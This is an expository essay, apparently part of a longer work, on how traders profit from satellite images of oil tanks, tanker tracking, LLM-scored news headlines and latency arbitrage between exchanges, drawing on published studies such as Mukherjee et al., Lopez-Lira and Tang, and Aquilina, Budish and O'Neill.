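Oil offers traders a much larger market. The world consumed about $1.7 trillion worth in 2018, and the US government publishes a weekly figure for how much oil the country has in storage. Traders have long tried to work out that figure early. Fortune (2017) describes seamen counting tankers through binoculars, helicopters flying infrared cameras over storage tanks, and observers using the heat of pumps to judge how much oil was moving through a pipeline. Traders now use satellites for part of this work.

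Oil companies keep much of their crude in tanks whose roofs float on the oil, since a gap between the oil and a fixed roof would let some of it evaporate. When the tank is full, the roof sits near the top of the wall. As the oil drains, the roof sinks, and the wall casts a wider shadow on it. The wall also casts a shadow on the ground outside. The sun strikes both at the same angle, so the angle cancels out in the ratio:

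share of the tank filled = 1 − (width of the shadow on the roof ÷ width of the shadow on the ground)

If the shadow on the ground is 20 metres wide and the one on the roof is 5 metres wide, the tank is three-quarters full. In a tank 80 metres across and 15 metres high, that is about 356,000 barrels. An error of half a metre in measuring the shadow on the roof changes the estimate by about 12,000 barrels, so sharp images are valuable. Until 2014, the US government didn't allow American companies to sell images with detail finer than half a metre to private customers.

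### Clouds as an experiment

*Eye in the sky* (Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, 2019), a working paper published in a journal in 2021, uses cloud cover to test whether these photographs gave traders new information. Ordinary satellite cameras can't photograph a tank through cloud, and clouds come and go independently of the oil market. This is a better test than comparing oil prices before and after satellite companies began selling their estimates, because other sources of information improved in the same years.

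The comparison works because oil storage is so concentrated that clouds over ten places can spoil an estimate for the whole country. Those ten places hold about a third of American storage capacity. One is Cushing, Oklahoma, a town of fewer than 8,000 people where several pipelines meet. Companies held 14% of the country's stocks there at the end of 2016.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, asks companies how much oil they held at 7 a.m. each Friday. It publishes the total at about 10:30 a.m. the following Wednesday. If inventories have risen more than traders expected, the price falls. But if satellite photographs have already revealed the rise, the price should barely react.

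Mukherjee and colleagues took hourly cloud records from the airport nearest to each of the ten places. They counted a week as cloudy if even its clearest day was cloudier than a set threshold, because one clear day is enough to photograph the tanks. As the expected change in stocks they used the average of the previous four weeks, and they treated the difference between that and the EIA's figure as the surprise. The equation was

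price change = α + β_clear × (surprise, in clear weeks) + β_cloudy × (surprise, in cloudy weeks)

for short periods around each announcement from 2014 to 2018. In cloudy weeks, a surprise of one standard deviation lowered the oil price by 51 to 55 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent). In clear weeks, the same surprise lowered it by 5 to 10 basis points, too little to distinguish from zero.

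They then ran the same test on 2007 to 2011, when few companies sold satellite estimates. The price reacted in both clear and cloudy weeks, by about as much as in the later cloudy weeks. This is good evidence that clouds mattered because of the satellites. Option prices also support this. In the later period, they implied a variance for oil about 10% higher after cloudy days than after clear ones, while in the earlier period the difference was negligible.

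The result calls for some caution. The study counted a week as cloudy if it fell in the cloudiest quarter of the sample, so the finding depends on about 65 announcements. The satellite estimates also look too rough to have had such an effect. The ones that Mukherjee and colleagues examined came from Orbital Insight, which also sold car counts, and missed the EIA's total by 26 million barrels on average, or about 6%. American oil stocks usually change by only a few million barrels in a week. The estimates could still have predicted that change if Orbital Insight's errors were much the same from week to week, since a steady error cancels out. But Orbital Insight began supplying individual clients only in February 2017, so any effect in the first three years of the test must have come from other companies' estimates.

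Mukherjee and colleagues tried the same method on Chinese manufacturing, using cloud cover over eight cities and an official monthly index. The differences went in the expected direction, but most were not statistically significant. A photograph shows how much oil is in a tank much more directly than it shows how busy a factory is.

In clear weeks, the profit went to traders who bought or sold on the photographs before Wednesday, and it shrank as more people did so. In cloudy weeks, knowing Wednesday's figure early would still have been profitable. A typical surprise is about 0.8 standard deviations, which would move the price about 0.42%, or roughly $210 on a thousand-barrel contract with oil at $50. A trader who knew the figure in advance and held 10,000 contracts on each of the 13 or so cloudy Wednesdays in a year would make about $27 million, before allowing for the effect of the trades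 on the price. Radar passes through cloud, and Orbital Insight was already adding it to its method in 2019. Once several firms have radar, the cloudy weeks should become as unprofitable as the clear ones.

This trade requires someone to know that Cushing matters and that companies report on Fridays, and then it requires accurate measurements of the shadows. The system that measures them doesn't need to know about wars, recessions or the price of petrol, because traders who know about those things have already factored them into the price, and the trade profits only from the effect of oil inventories.

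### Following the tankers

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that watching the straits around Singapore, where tankers from the Middle East converge, may be enough to estimate China's oil imports.

Radio makes this possible without binoculars. International rules require large ships on foreign voyages to carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which is meant to prevent collisions. While the ship is moving, the transmitter broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed every few seconds. Less often, it sends the destination and the draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), both of which the crew type in by hand. Receivers on coasts and satellites pick up the signals, and companies sell the records to traders.

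Traders can estimate how much oil a tanker has loaded from the change in its draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. Suppose a large tanker covers 17,000 square metres at the waterline. Each extra metre of draught then means about 17,400 tonnes of added weight. If the tanker arrives at a terminal drawing 11 metres and leaves drawing 21, it has gained about 174,000 tonnes. An empty tanker carries seawater as ballast to keep it stable, and pumps it out while loading. If it pumped out 90,000 tonnes, it must have taken on about 264,000 tonnes of oil, or 1.9 million barrels.

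A tanker's loading terminal indicates whose oil it is carrying, and its heading and stated destination suggest who will receive it. At 12 knots, the 6,000-nautical-mile voyage from the Persian Gulf to eastern China takes about three weeks, so a trader can estimate China's arrivals well before the customs figures appear. It is harder to tell how much these estimates are worth than it was for the storage tanks. Researchers could compare clear weeks with cloudy ones, when satellites couldn't see the tanks, but clouds don't block the radio signals used to track ships.

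Ship tracking is vulnerable because it depends on crews' cooperation. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil may switch off their transmitters ("going dark") or broadcast a false position ("spoofing"). A crew can also enter the wrong draught. On the tanker above, entering 15 metres instead of 21 would conceal about 760,000 barrels.

Errors of this kind don't average out the way errors in counting cars do, because the ships missing from the data are the ones whose operators have something to hide. Suppose a country under sanctions sends out 30 tankers a month and ten of them switch off their transmitters, so tracking data show only 20. If enforcement then relaxes and all 30 leave their transmitters on, recorded exports rise by half, although the country is selling the same amount of oil as before. A trader who took the data literally would expect a large increase in supply and sell oil.

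An analyst can recover some of what is missing. If a tanker's signal disappears while it is riding high in the water and returns ten days later with the hull much deeper, it probably loaded somewhere in between, and its top speed limits where. A satellite photograph can show that the tanker isn't at the position it is broadcasting. If it passed its oil to another tanker at sea, the analyst has to follow that one too. These sources have to be interpreted together, because a gap in the signal is more suspicious off a port under sanctions than where reception is poor. A system for this would need to know about sanctions, ports and the habits of shipowners, and its knowledge would have to be updated as crews found new ways to hide. This requires much broader knowledge than measuring shadows does, but far less than modelling the whole world would.

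### The day oil cost less than nothing

The contract for oil delivered at Cushing in May settled at minus $37.63 a barrel on 20 April 2020, a day before it expired.

Storage normally makes this impossible. If May oil is much cheaper than June oil, anyone with an empty tank can buy the May oil, store it for a month and deliver it in June. Their buying pulls the May price back up. On 20 April the June contract was still worth about $20 a barrel, so a person with room at Cushing for a thousand barrels could have made about $58,000, less the cost of storing them. Hardly anyone trading the May contract that day had the room. Mannes, who had traded commodities at Jane Street, said on Signals and Threads that there weren't enough people willing to step in and pay for the oil. The contract's final settlement was above zero.

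Mannes added that the broken software may have kept out some of the traders who would usually buy after a steep fall. Other traders used models that estimated the value of oil companies from the price of crude, and had to decide whether to enter a negative price.

Photographs of the tanks would have helped a trader that week, because the shadows show how much oil each tank holds. But they don't show whether companies have already reserved the empty space, which would make it unavailable. The trader also had to know that this contract ends in the delivery of real barrels, whereas some oil futures settle in cash against an index, so their holders don't need storage. Finally, the trader had to know that many holders were financial traders who had nowhere to store oil and one day left to close their positions.

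None of these facts meant much without the others, so adding up separate forecasts would not have produced the answer. This supports step 4, the claim that one model has to consider the facts together, better than the car park or orange grove examples do. But all of these facts belong to the oil trade, and an experienced oil trader would have known them. Nobody needed to understand the pandemic in depth, because rising oil inventories already showed the collapse in demand.

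Recognizing that the price could fall below zero did require general reasoning, because the contract's past prices gave no hint of it. Someone had to ask what a barrel of oil is worth to a person who must take delivery and has nowhere to store it. A firm could profit for years from measuring tank shadows every week without asking that question. It would have needed the answer once, mainly to avoid paying someone to take its oil.

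## Machines that read the news

Car counts, tank shadows and ships' radio signals each measure one kind of thing, while news can be about anything that moves a price, from a frost to a lawsuit. It is also text that anyone can read. One of the first machines to show results in forecasting prices from news could do little more than count words, although the task would seem to need the broad knowledge that Minsky's argument calls for.

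### Counting gloomy words

*Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) studied the Wall Street Journal column "Abreast of the Market" from 1984 to 1999. The column explained what share prices had just done and why. Its writers were journalists, few of whom had studied much economics, who collected traders' opinions by telephone. They usually began writing before the market closed, so the column was unlikely to contain facts that traders on the exchange didn't know.

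A program counted how many of the column's words fell into each of 77 categories from a Harvard dictionary, such as a list of 2,291 negative words. Many of the counts rise and fall together, so Tetlock combined them into one score, using the weighted sum that varied most from day to day. He called the score pessimism because words about negative outlooks, weakness, failure and falling dominated it. He took each year's weights from the previous year's columns to avoid look-ahead bias.

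He then related the score to the Dow Jones index of large American companies:

Dow's return today = α + β₁ × (pessimism 1 day ago) + … + β₅ × (pessimism 5 days ago) + other terms

The other terms control for recent returns, trading volume, volatility, the day of the week and the crash of October 1987. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow's return the next day was 8.1 basis points lower, which is more than its average daily gain of 5.4. Over the following four days, the Dow regained 6.8 basis points.

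Tetlock concluded that the score measured investors' mood, or their willingness to take risk, which pushed prices down for only a few days. New information about companies would have kept prices down. The writers were also gloomier after the market fell, so the column partly reflected the mood it predicted.

Tetlock calculated what a trader could have earned by buying the Dow's shares for one day if the column had few negative words and selling them short if it had many. The strategy would have earned 4.4 basis points per trade, or 7.3% a year, and made money in 12 of 15 years. Those figures leave out trading costs, which Tetlock thought might exceed 4.4 basis points.

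He and two colleagues then studied individual companies rather than the whole market. In *More than Words* (2008), they counted negative words in news stories from 1980 to 2004 about companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. LeCompte, who summarises investment research for traders, reports that buying after positive stories and selling after negative ones earned 21.1% a year before costs but nothing after them.

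Counting words can also miss negation. Tetlock gave the example of "No, the economy is not strong" and a second sentence that denies it by adding another "not". The program finds the same important words in both, although they have opposite meanings.

### One headline, two methods

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and it can usually tell those two sentences apart. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether this ability helps to predict share prices. Their prompt told ChatGPT to act as a financial expert and judge whether a headline was good or bad for a named company's share price in the short term. The model had to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN and give a one-sentence explanation. They scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0. The system then traded on these scores by fixed rules, so it was simpler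 than the agents that trade by themselves.

One headline in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study was "Rimini Street Fined $630,000 in Case Against Oracle". If a word list marks "fined" and "against" as negative and no other word as positive, a program that counts words would sell Oracle's stock. A commercial news-scoring service made the same mistake and gave the headline −0.52 for Oracle. ChatGPT answered YES, meaning the news was good for Oracle, and explained that the fine could raise confidence in Oracle's ability to protect its intellectual property and so increase demand for its products.

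The headline's grammar shows that Rimini Street pays the fine, but a reader needs to know about the two companies to see how the news affects Oracle. Rimini Street sells support for Oracle's software to Oracle's own customers, so a court ruling against it helps Oracle. The headline mentions neither the rivalry nor intellectual property, so the model must have learned about both in training. A word count gives the headline a single score, although the news is bad for Rimini Street and good for Oracle.

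A headline can also sound better than the news it reports. When the insurer Cigna gave up trying to buy its rival Humana and announced a share buyback, the scoring service rated the headline +0.65 for Humana. GPT-4, a later and larger OpenAI model, answered NO, because Humana's shareholders had lost the premium that a buyer might have paid.

ChatGPT's answer about Oracle was probably of little use to a trader, however. Oracle's revenue is more than $40 billion a year, so it takes in the amount of the fine, $630,000, about every eight minutes. A human analyst would have seen the fine as good news but ignored it because it was so small. ChatGPT gave the headline a score of 1, the same score it would give an offer to buy Oracle at a large premium.

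### What the headlines earned

The October 2025 version of Lopez-Lira and Tang's paper covers 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. The version of GPT-4 they used was trained on no text from after September 2021, so it could not have learned in training what happened after each headline. About four-fifths of the headlines came out while the market was closed. For those, the strategy bought companies with positive scores and sold short those with negative ones when the market opened, then closed the positions at the end of the day.

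It earned 0.34% a day before costs. The result depends heavily on what a trade costs:

| Cost of buying and later selling | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 700% |
| 5 basis points | over 300% |
| 10 basis points | over 100% |
| 20 basis points | no profit |

The strategy replaced nearly all its positions every day, with a turnover of about 190%. A trading cost of 20 basis points would therefore have taken about 38 basis points a day, more than the 34 it earned. Replacing only a quarter of the positions each day cut turnover to 46%, but at a cost of 10 basis points, this raised the annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) only from 1.29 to 1.34.

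Most of the profit came from bad news, since the short positions earned 26 of the 34 basis points. It also came disproportionately from small companies. Among companies small enough to rank in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by size, returns were about 0.98 percentage points higher after a headline scored YES than after one scored NO. For larger companies, the difference was 0.17 points. Small companies' shares are the most expensive to trade, and a short seller also has to pay to borrow them, which the flat costs in the table don't cover.

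The kind of news also mattered. Prices kept moving in the direction of GPT-4's answer after news that insiders had traded their own company's shares (by 26 basis points), after dividend announcements (22) and after presentations at healthcare conferences (34). They did not reliably keep moving after earnings reports or clinical trial results. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue that markets react slowly to news that is hard to interpret, but their results only partly fit this. Prices adjusted at once to clinical trial results, which are hard to interpret, and lagged after dividend announcements, which are easy to interpret and which GPT-4 handled no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It seems more likely that many traders watch earnings and drug trials, while few follow a small company's dividend.

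### What happened as the models spread

Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy did worse in each successive period. The last column gives a rough standard error, about 1/√T for a Sharpe ratio measured over T years.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

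Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders were adopting language models and competing the profit away, as happened to the published trading patterns that McLean and Pontiff tracked. The decline in the Sharpe ratio is probably real, since the total fall is about twice its standard error, though chance could explain each step. The cause is less clear. The Sharpe ratio had already fallen a long way when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds and other asset managers began using generative AI in large numbers during 2022, but GPT-4 only became public in March 2023. They accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

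*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline in a different kind of strategy. It tested a strategy based on TimesFM, a general model for forecasting series of numbers, which uses past prices and no news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden change when new versions of the model came out. Profits from trading on headlines may therefore have fallen partly for reasons unrelated to headlines.

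The edge hadn't disappeared by May 2024. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) used news up to January 2026 and tested Meta's LLaMA-3 only on stories published after its training data ended and the model was released. LLaMA-3 had the highest Sharpe ratio of the methods compared, which included word lists and smaller language models, after costs of 5 basis points. It still made money under stricter assumptions about costs and the amount invested, though its advantage varied with the kind of news. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) partly disagrees with Lopez-Lira and Tang, finding that prices do keep drifting after earnings news. It relates this to an earlier study of 16 markets, in which news affected small companies' shares for days.

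Other researchers have returned to Tetlock's question about the market as a whole. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that only ChatGPT, of the models it compared, could identify economic news related to the market's future return.

### The explosions that did not happen

All these tests assume that the news is true. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, the Associated Press's Twitter account posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Hackers had taken over the account, which had 1.9 million followers. Brown, a trader, writes in the blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* that S&P 500 futures began to fall about two minutes later, dropped some 16 points and were back at their earlier level within six minutes of the tweet. The Week reported that the S&P 500 lost 0.9%,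 or about $136 billion, at its lowest. The oil price and bond yields also fell, according to WatersTechnology's *2013 Review*.

A well-informed reader had several reasons for doubt. Hackers had recently used other news organisations' accounts to post false stories about Syria, as ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013) pointed out that day. The wording was also odd, since AP's house style puts "President" before the name. Reporters from many organisations work inside the White House, so real explosions should have produced many separate reports within a minute or two. Almost a year earlier, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, had even forecast a market crash caused by hackers planting a false story and automated accounts repeating it, as Gandel (2013) recalls in *Tweet retreat*.

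R&D World reports that users retweeted the tweet 4,000 times in less than five minutes. The repetition made it look better supported than it was, since every copy had the same source. Programs that trade on news can also mistake repetition for confirmation. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) criticises earlier systems for scoring every headline separately, so that an event gains weight just because many outlets repeat it.

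Selling may have been reasonable, though. If a real attack would have taken 3% off share prices, a fall of 0.9% was the right response to a 30% chance that the report was true, and that estimate was not absurd eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing. A trader who knew about the earlier hacks might have put the chance at 2%. For that trader, buying at the bottom had an expected gain of 0.84% within minutes, in a market large enough to absorb a great deal of money. Broad knowledge was worth far more here than in the case of Oracle's fine.

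The knowledge also had to be recent. A language model whose training data ended a month earlier would have had no information about the latest hacks unless someone supplied the news. With Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt, it would have been unlikely to take them into account, because the prompt asks whether a headline is good or bad for a share, not whether the headline is true.

Many commentators blamed trading programs for the crash. Gandel reported in Fortune that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news feeds that gave words sentiment scores for computers to add up, much as Tetlock's program did. A sentence about explosions, the White House and an injured president would presumably have scored very badly. A company called Streambase had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009, but it wasn't clear whether the Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters feeds included Twitter.

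The timing counts somewhat against the commentators. A program that traded directly on the tweet would have sold within a second, but Brown's charts show a gap of about two minutes, long enough for people to read the tweet and sell. Programs may well have joined in afterwards, but many of them react to falling prices and would have sold without reading anything. Brown's evidence is only one trader's reading of his own charts, and a few quick sales might not show up on them. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* also blames human traders. Nobody has shown publicly that machines started the fall, and *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic article, warns that claims about cause are hard to support because firms keep their algorithms secret.

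### Being first and understanding more

Lopez-Lira and Tang's figures roughly separate the two advantages. Between the market's close and its next opening, the companies that GPT-4 scored YES overnight outperformed those it scored NO by 3.06%. The gap widened by another 0.34 percentage points the next day and 0.19 the day after. So about 85% of the total movement came before an ordinary trader could buy at the opening price. Some of the 3.06% may have come before the headlines, in which case even the first trader to read them could not have earned all of it.

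The same pattern is clearer for news released during trading hours. GPT-4's answers didn't predict the return between one minute and 15 minutes after the release, although they did predict the return over the rest of the day. The large first reaction had apparently finished within a minute. Profiting from it requires competing with fast traders on speed, but only a modest understanding of the news. GPT-4's scores for overnight news were right on balance about the direction of the first reaction on 93% of days, as were GPT-3.5's. The figure for DistilBART, a much smaller model, was 87%.

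Understanding the news mattered more for the slower price movement that followed. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4's scores and 1.26 with DistilBART's, and it lost money with even simpler models such as GPT-2. With GPT-3.5's scores the ratio was only 1.66, but that exaggerates the model's weakness. The strategy earned 0.29% a day with GPT-3.5, not far below the 0.34% with GPT-4, and its returns varied more because it sold only about six companies short each day, compared with 20 with GPT-4.

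Lopez-Lira and Tang also tried a narrower method. They converted each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and trained a simple classifier on how share prices had moved after past headlines. For overnight news, with 105,742 examples, this reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.53, fairly close to GPT-4's 2.97. For daytime news, with 26,109 examples, it reached 1.71 against GPT-4's 2.63. The method wasn't wholly narrow, because the embeddings came from an OpenAI model trained on a wide range of text. Still, the comparison suggests that general understanding is most useful where there are few past cases to learn from. The false tweet is an extreme example, because it had almost no precedent.

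GPT-4 judged each headline separately and a rule added up the scores, so none of the profitable reading required a model to connect distant facts. These results are good evidence that a news trader gains from broad knowledge, but weak evidence for step 4 of the opening argument, in which one model has to consider many current facts together.

The method couldn't absorb much money either. After a cost of 5 basis points, it would earn about 0.245% a day, or some 62% a year. To earn a billion dollars a year, a fund would need about $1.6 billion on each side, so it would have to sell short roughly $80 million of each of 20 companies every morning. In most small companies, far less than $80 million of stock changes hands in a day.

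Rivals can also get the same signal, since Lopez-Lira and Tang used a model that OpenAI sells to anyone and a prompt of a few sentences. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, the signal costs almost nothing, so prices should come to reflect nearly all of it. Only firms with very low trading costs can capture any remaining profit, and Lopez-Lira and Tang identify market makers as the most likely to do so.

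## Races between fast traders

In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, speed mattered more than understanding in the first minute after a headline. Some firms trade without reading the news. They wait for a price to move on one exchange, then trade on another before the quotes there update. This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting by trading against an out-of-date quote before its owner can withdraw it. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a trader needs a world model, because the winner uses almost no information and the loser may know far more.

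### One race, message by message

Futures on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, while an exchange-traded fund that holds the index's stocks trades on exchanges whose computers are in New Jersey. One share of the fund is worth about a tenth of the index. Suppose the index is at 5,000, and a market maker offers to buy or sell 1,000 of the fund's shares, buying at $500.00 and selling at $500.02. Then the future jumps by half a point in Chicago. Each share of the fund is now worth 5 cents more, or about $500.06, so the offer to sell at $500.02 is 4 cents too cheap.

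Three trading firms and the market maker learn of the jump at the same moment and react. The times below are invented and are given in microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news reaches New Jersey.

| Time | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Firm A: buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Buys all 1,000 |
| 15 | Firm B: buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Fails, no shares left |
| 22 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Fails, too late |
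| 31 | Firm C: buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Fails, no shares left |

Firm A has made about $40 at the market maker's expense. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so somebody always comes first, even when everyone has the same equipment. The market maker also has only one message in the race against three, so if all four are equally fast, it loses three times out of four.

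Unlike the customer in the first section's example, who profited because she knew about a contract that others didn't, firm A knew nothing that the market maker didn't also know. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that firm A's profit comes from the design of the exchange. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. The market maker would then nearly always have time to cancel. If it didn't, firms A, B and C would have to outbid one another, which would raise the price to about $500.06.

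### Chicago and New York, 2005 to 2011

Budish, Cramton and Shim studied this same pair, the S&P 500 future and the fund. The two prices track the same shares, but their correlation breaks down over intervals as short as a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), so a fast trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Light needs about 4 milliseconds to cover the distance between the two markets. Although the opportunities became shorter, they were as profitable in 2011 as in 2005. In total, the trade was worth about $75 million a year.

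It makes sense that the profit held up, because the value of a stale quote depends on how far the price has jumped and how many shares the quote covers, not on how fast the winner is. Competition reduced the return in McLean and Pontiff's study of published trading patterns, but in the Chicago trade it raised the cost of taking part. Firms paid for microwave links between cities, undersea fibre-optic cables, trading rules built into chips and space on the rooftops next to exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. If every firm stopped buying speed, each would win about as many races as before and save the money, but a firm that stopped alone would lose its races, and faster firms would pick off its quotes.

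These figures are out of date. By 2021 firms were measuring their speed in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The profits may not be constant everywhere. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked pairs of linked arbitrage orders on two cryptocurrency exchanges. Over the long run, the time between the first order and the second was shrinking, as in Chicago, but profit per pair was falling. The paper suggests growing competition as the cause, though traders may also have learned to send the second order without waiting for confirmation that the first had gone through.

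### Records of the losers

The $75 million covers one trade that researchers knew how to look for. To measure all the races on an exchange, they need to see the losing attempts, which the usual records omit. In the example above, a public data feed would show only a purchase of 1,000 shares at $500.02, just as it would if an ordinary investor had bought them. It would not show the messages from firms B and C or the market maker's attempt to cancel, because these never changed the order book.

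The exchange has a record of failed attempts because it replies to every message. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had the legal power to demand. They cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, the last point at which a firm's own speed makes a difference.

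Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one had to be trying to trade, since two firms cancelling their own quotes are not competing. The messages also had to be close enough together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. A second message that arrived sooner than that must have been a response to something else, most likely the news that prompted the first.

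"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races per share per day in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. That is about one race a minute. Coincidence can't explain this, because if messages arrived at random, an average share would have one or two pairs a day within 200 microseconds of each other.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. The average was 79 microseconds because some races were much less close. In about 4% of races, the exchange first processed the message that arrived second, because one of its entry points was slightly quicker than another. In an average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for 22% of the value traded.

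Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. They mostly tried to trade on other firms' stale quotes. Orders to trade won about 90% of the races, and cancellations won about 10%. Firms outside the top six had posted the quotes for 58% of the shares traded in races, but they tried to cancel in about 8% of the races where they had a quote at risk, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time a slower firm realizes its quote is stale, the firm has already been notified that someone traded on it.

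### From half a tick to five billion dollars

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price paid with the midpoint, ten seconds later, between the best offers to buy and to sell. The average FTSE 100 race was worth 0.48 of a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change) per share, or 0.16 pence, and £1.95 for all the shares on offer in the race.

The median race earned nothing, and the average profit depends on a minority of better races. Across all 350 companies, 29% of races had lost money after ten seconds, presumably because the signal was only roughly right or because other news arrived. Among races that didn't break even, about 70% made money when valued within a second. These are still much better odds than in most trading. Doug Cifu, chief executive of the high-speed trading firm Virtu, has said that 51 to 52% of its trades make money.

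The sums then build up as follows, with 253 trading days to a year.

| What is counted | Prize |
|---|---|
| One race in an average FTSE 100 share | £1.95 |
| That share for a day (537 races) | £1,047 |
| That share for a year | about £265,000 |
| All 350 companies on the London exchange for a year | about £33 million |
| The same on every British trading venue | about £60 million |
| Share markets worldwide, 2018 | $4.8 billion |

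The first two rows are measurements, the next two are based on the assumption that the rest of the year was like those 43 days, and the last two are extrapolations. Aquilina and colleagues divided the race profits by all trading in the sample and got 0.42 basis points, or £42 for every £1 million traded. They then applied that rate to other venues and countries. All these sums are before the cost of microwave links, chips and engineers, so the firms' net profit is smaller.

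Market makers pay this prize in the first instance and recover it through wider spreads. The market maker in the first section's example earned 2 cents a share from ordinary customers and needed 49 trades of 100 shares to cover each $98 loss to an informed one. Suppose it also loses $20 in races over the same 49 trades. It then has to earn 2.4 cents a share:

49 × $2.40 = $97.60 (loss to the informed customer) + $20 (loss in races)

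The races widen the spread from 4 cents to 4.8, so ending them would cut it by a sixth. I chose the $20 figure to match what happened in London.

In the market that Aquilina and colleagues studied, races cost 0.53 basis points on all trading outside races, compared with an average half-spread of just over 3 basis points. They conclude that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage.

### Outside London

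In 2016 Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". The London data rule out his claim for London, but the $5 billion figure is much less certain than the count of races.

The estimate depends first on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide total is $2.3 billion with a limit of 50 microseconds and $8.4 billion with a limit of 3 milliseconds. The longer limit counts races between firms of unequal speed, but it also includes some traders who were reacting to newer information.

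The sample also covers only one country over nine weeks, which included the worldwide fall in share prices of late August 2015. The fall matters less than it might seem, because trading rose along with profits on volatile days, and profit per pound traded stayed between 0.31 and 0.54 basis points on every day of the sample.

Extending the London results to other countries takes a bigger assumption, and Aquilina and colleagues say they did not adjust for differences between markets. About 58% of their worldwide total comes from American exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) points out that the London races took place at a single venue, where the result depended on which order reached one computer first. In the United States, 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues traded the same shares when Aquilina and colleagues wrote, so a price change on one could leave quotes on all the others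 out of date. That suggests more races than in London, though perhaps for fewer shares each.

China is a reason to think the $5 billion total is too high. Shanghai and Shenzhen supply about an eighth of it, but in 2018 anyone selling shares there paid a tax of 10 basis points, while the average London race earned 1.7 basis points. Few races like London's could have been profitable there. On the other hand, the total leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where many prices are tied together as closely as those of the S&P 500 future and the fund that tracks the same index. Something between $2 billion and $10 billion a year seems reasonable for shares, so the $5 billion figure is only a rough estimate.

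Better evidence would require records of failed messages from other exchanges, which recent studies have lacked. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined public data from the Chicago futures exchange CME and found orders arriving within microseconds of one another. It treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm them, because the public feed omits failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that events in its order-book data were most often about 29 microseconds apart. It explains this gap as the time a message takes to travel from the exchange to a trader's computer and back, including only a few microseconds for the decision. Some events closer together than that belong to races, and others are coincidences.

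### Whether fast traders improve prices

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites two studies in support. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that high-frequency traders tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. Carrion (2013) found that prices reflect market-wide news faster on days when these traders are more active. Hendershott and colleagues also found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads.

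The first finding is weaker support than it looks. Firm A would count as having improved the price because it bought the fund's shares just before a lasting rise, even though the news was already public in Chicago and the market maker was about to correct its quote. When the top six firms tried and failed to cancel a quote, nearly all of their attempts came within 3 milliseconds of the start of the race. So the price was corrected a few milliseconds sooner than it would have been without the race, and it is hard to think of an investor or company whose decisions would depend on that.

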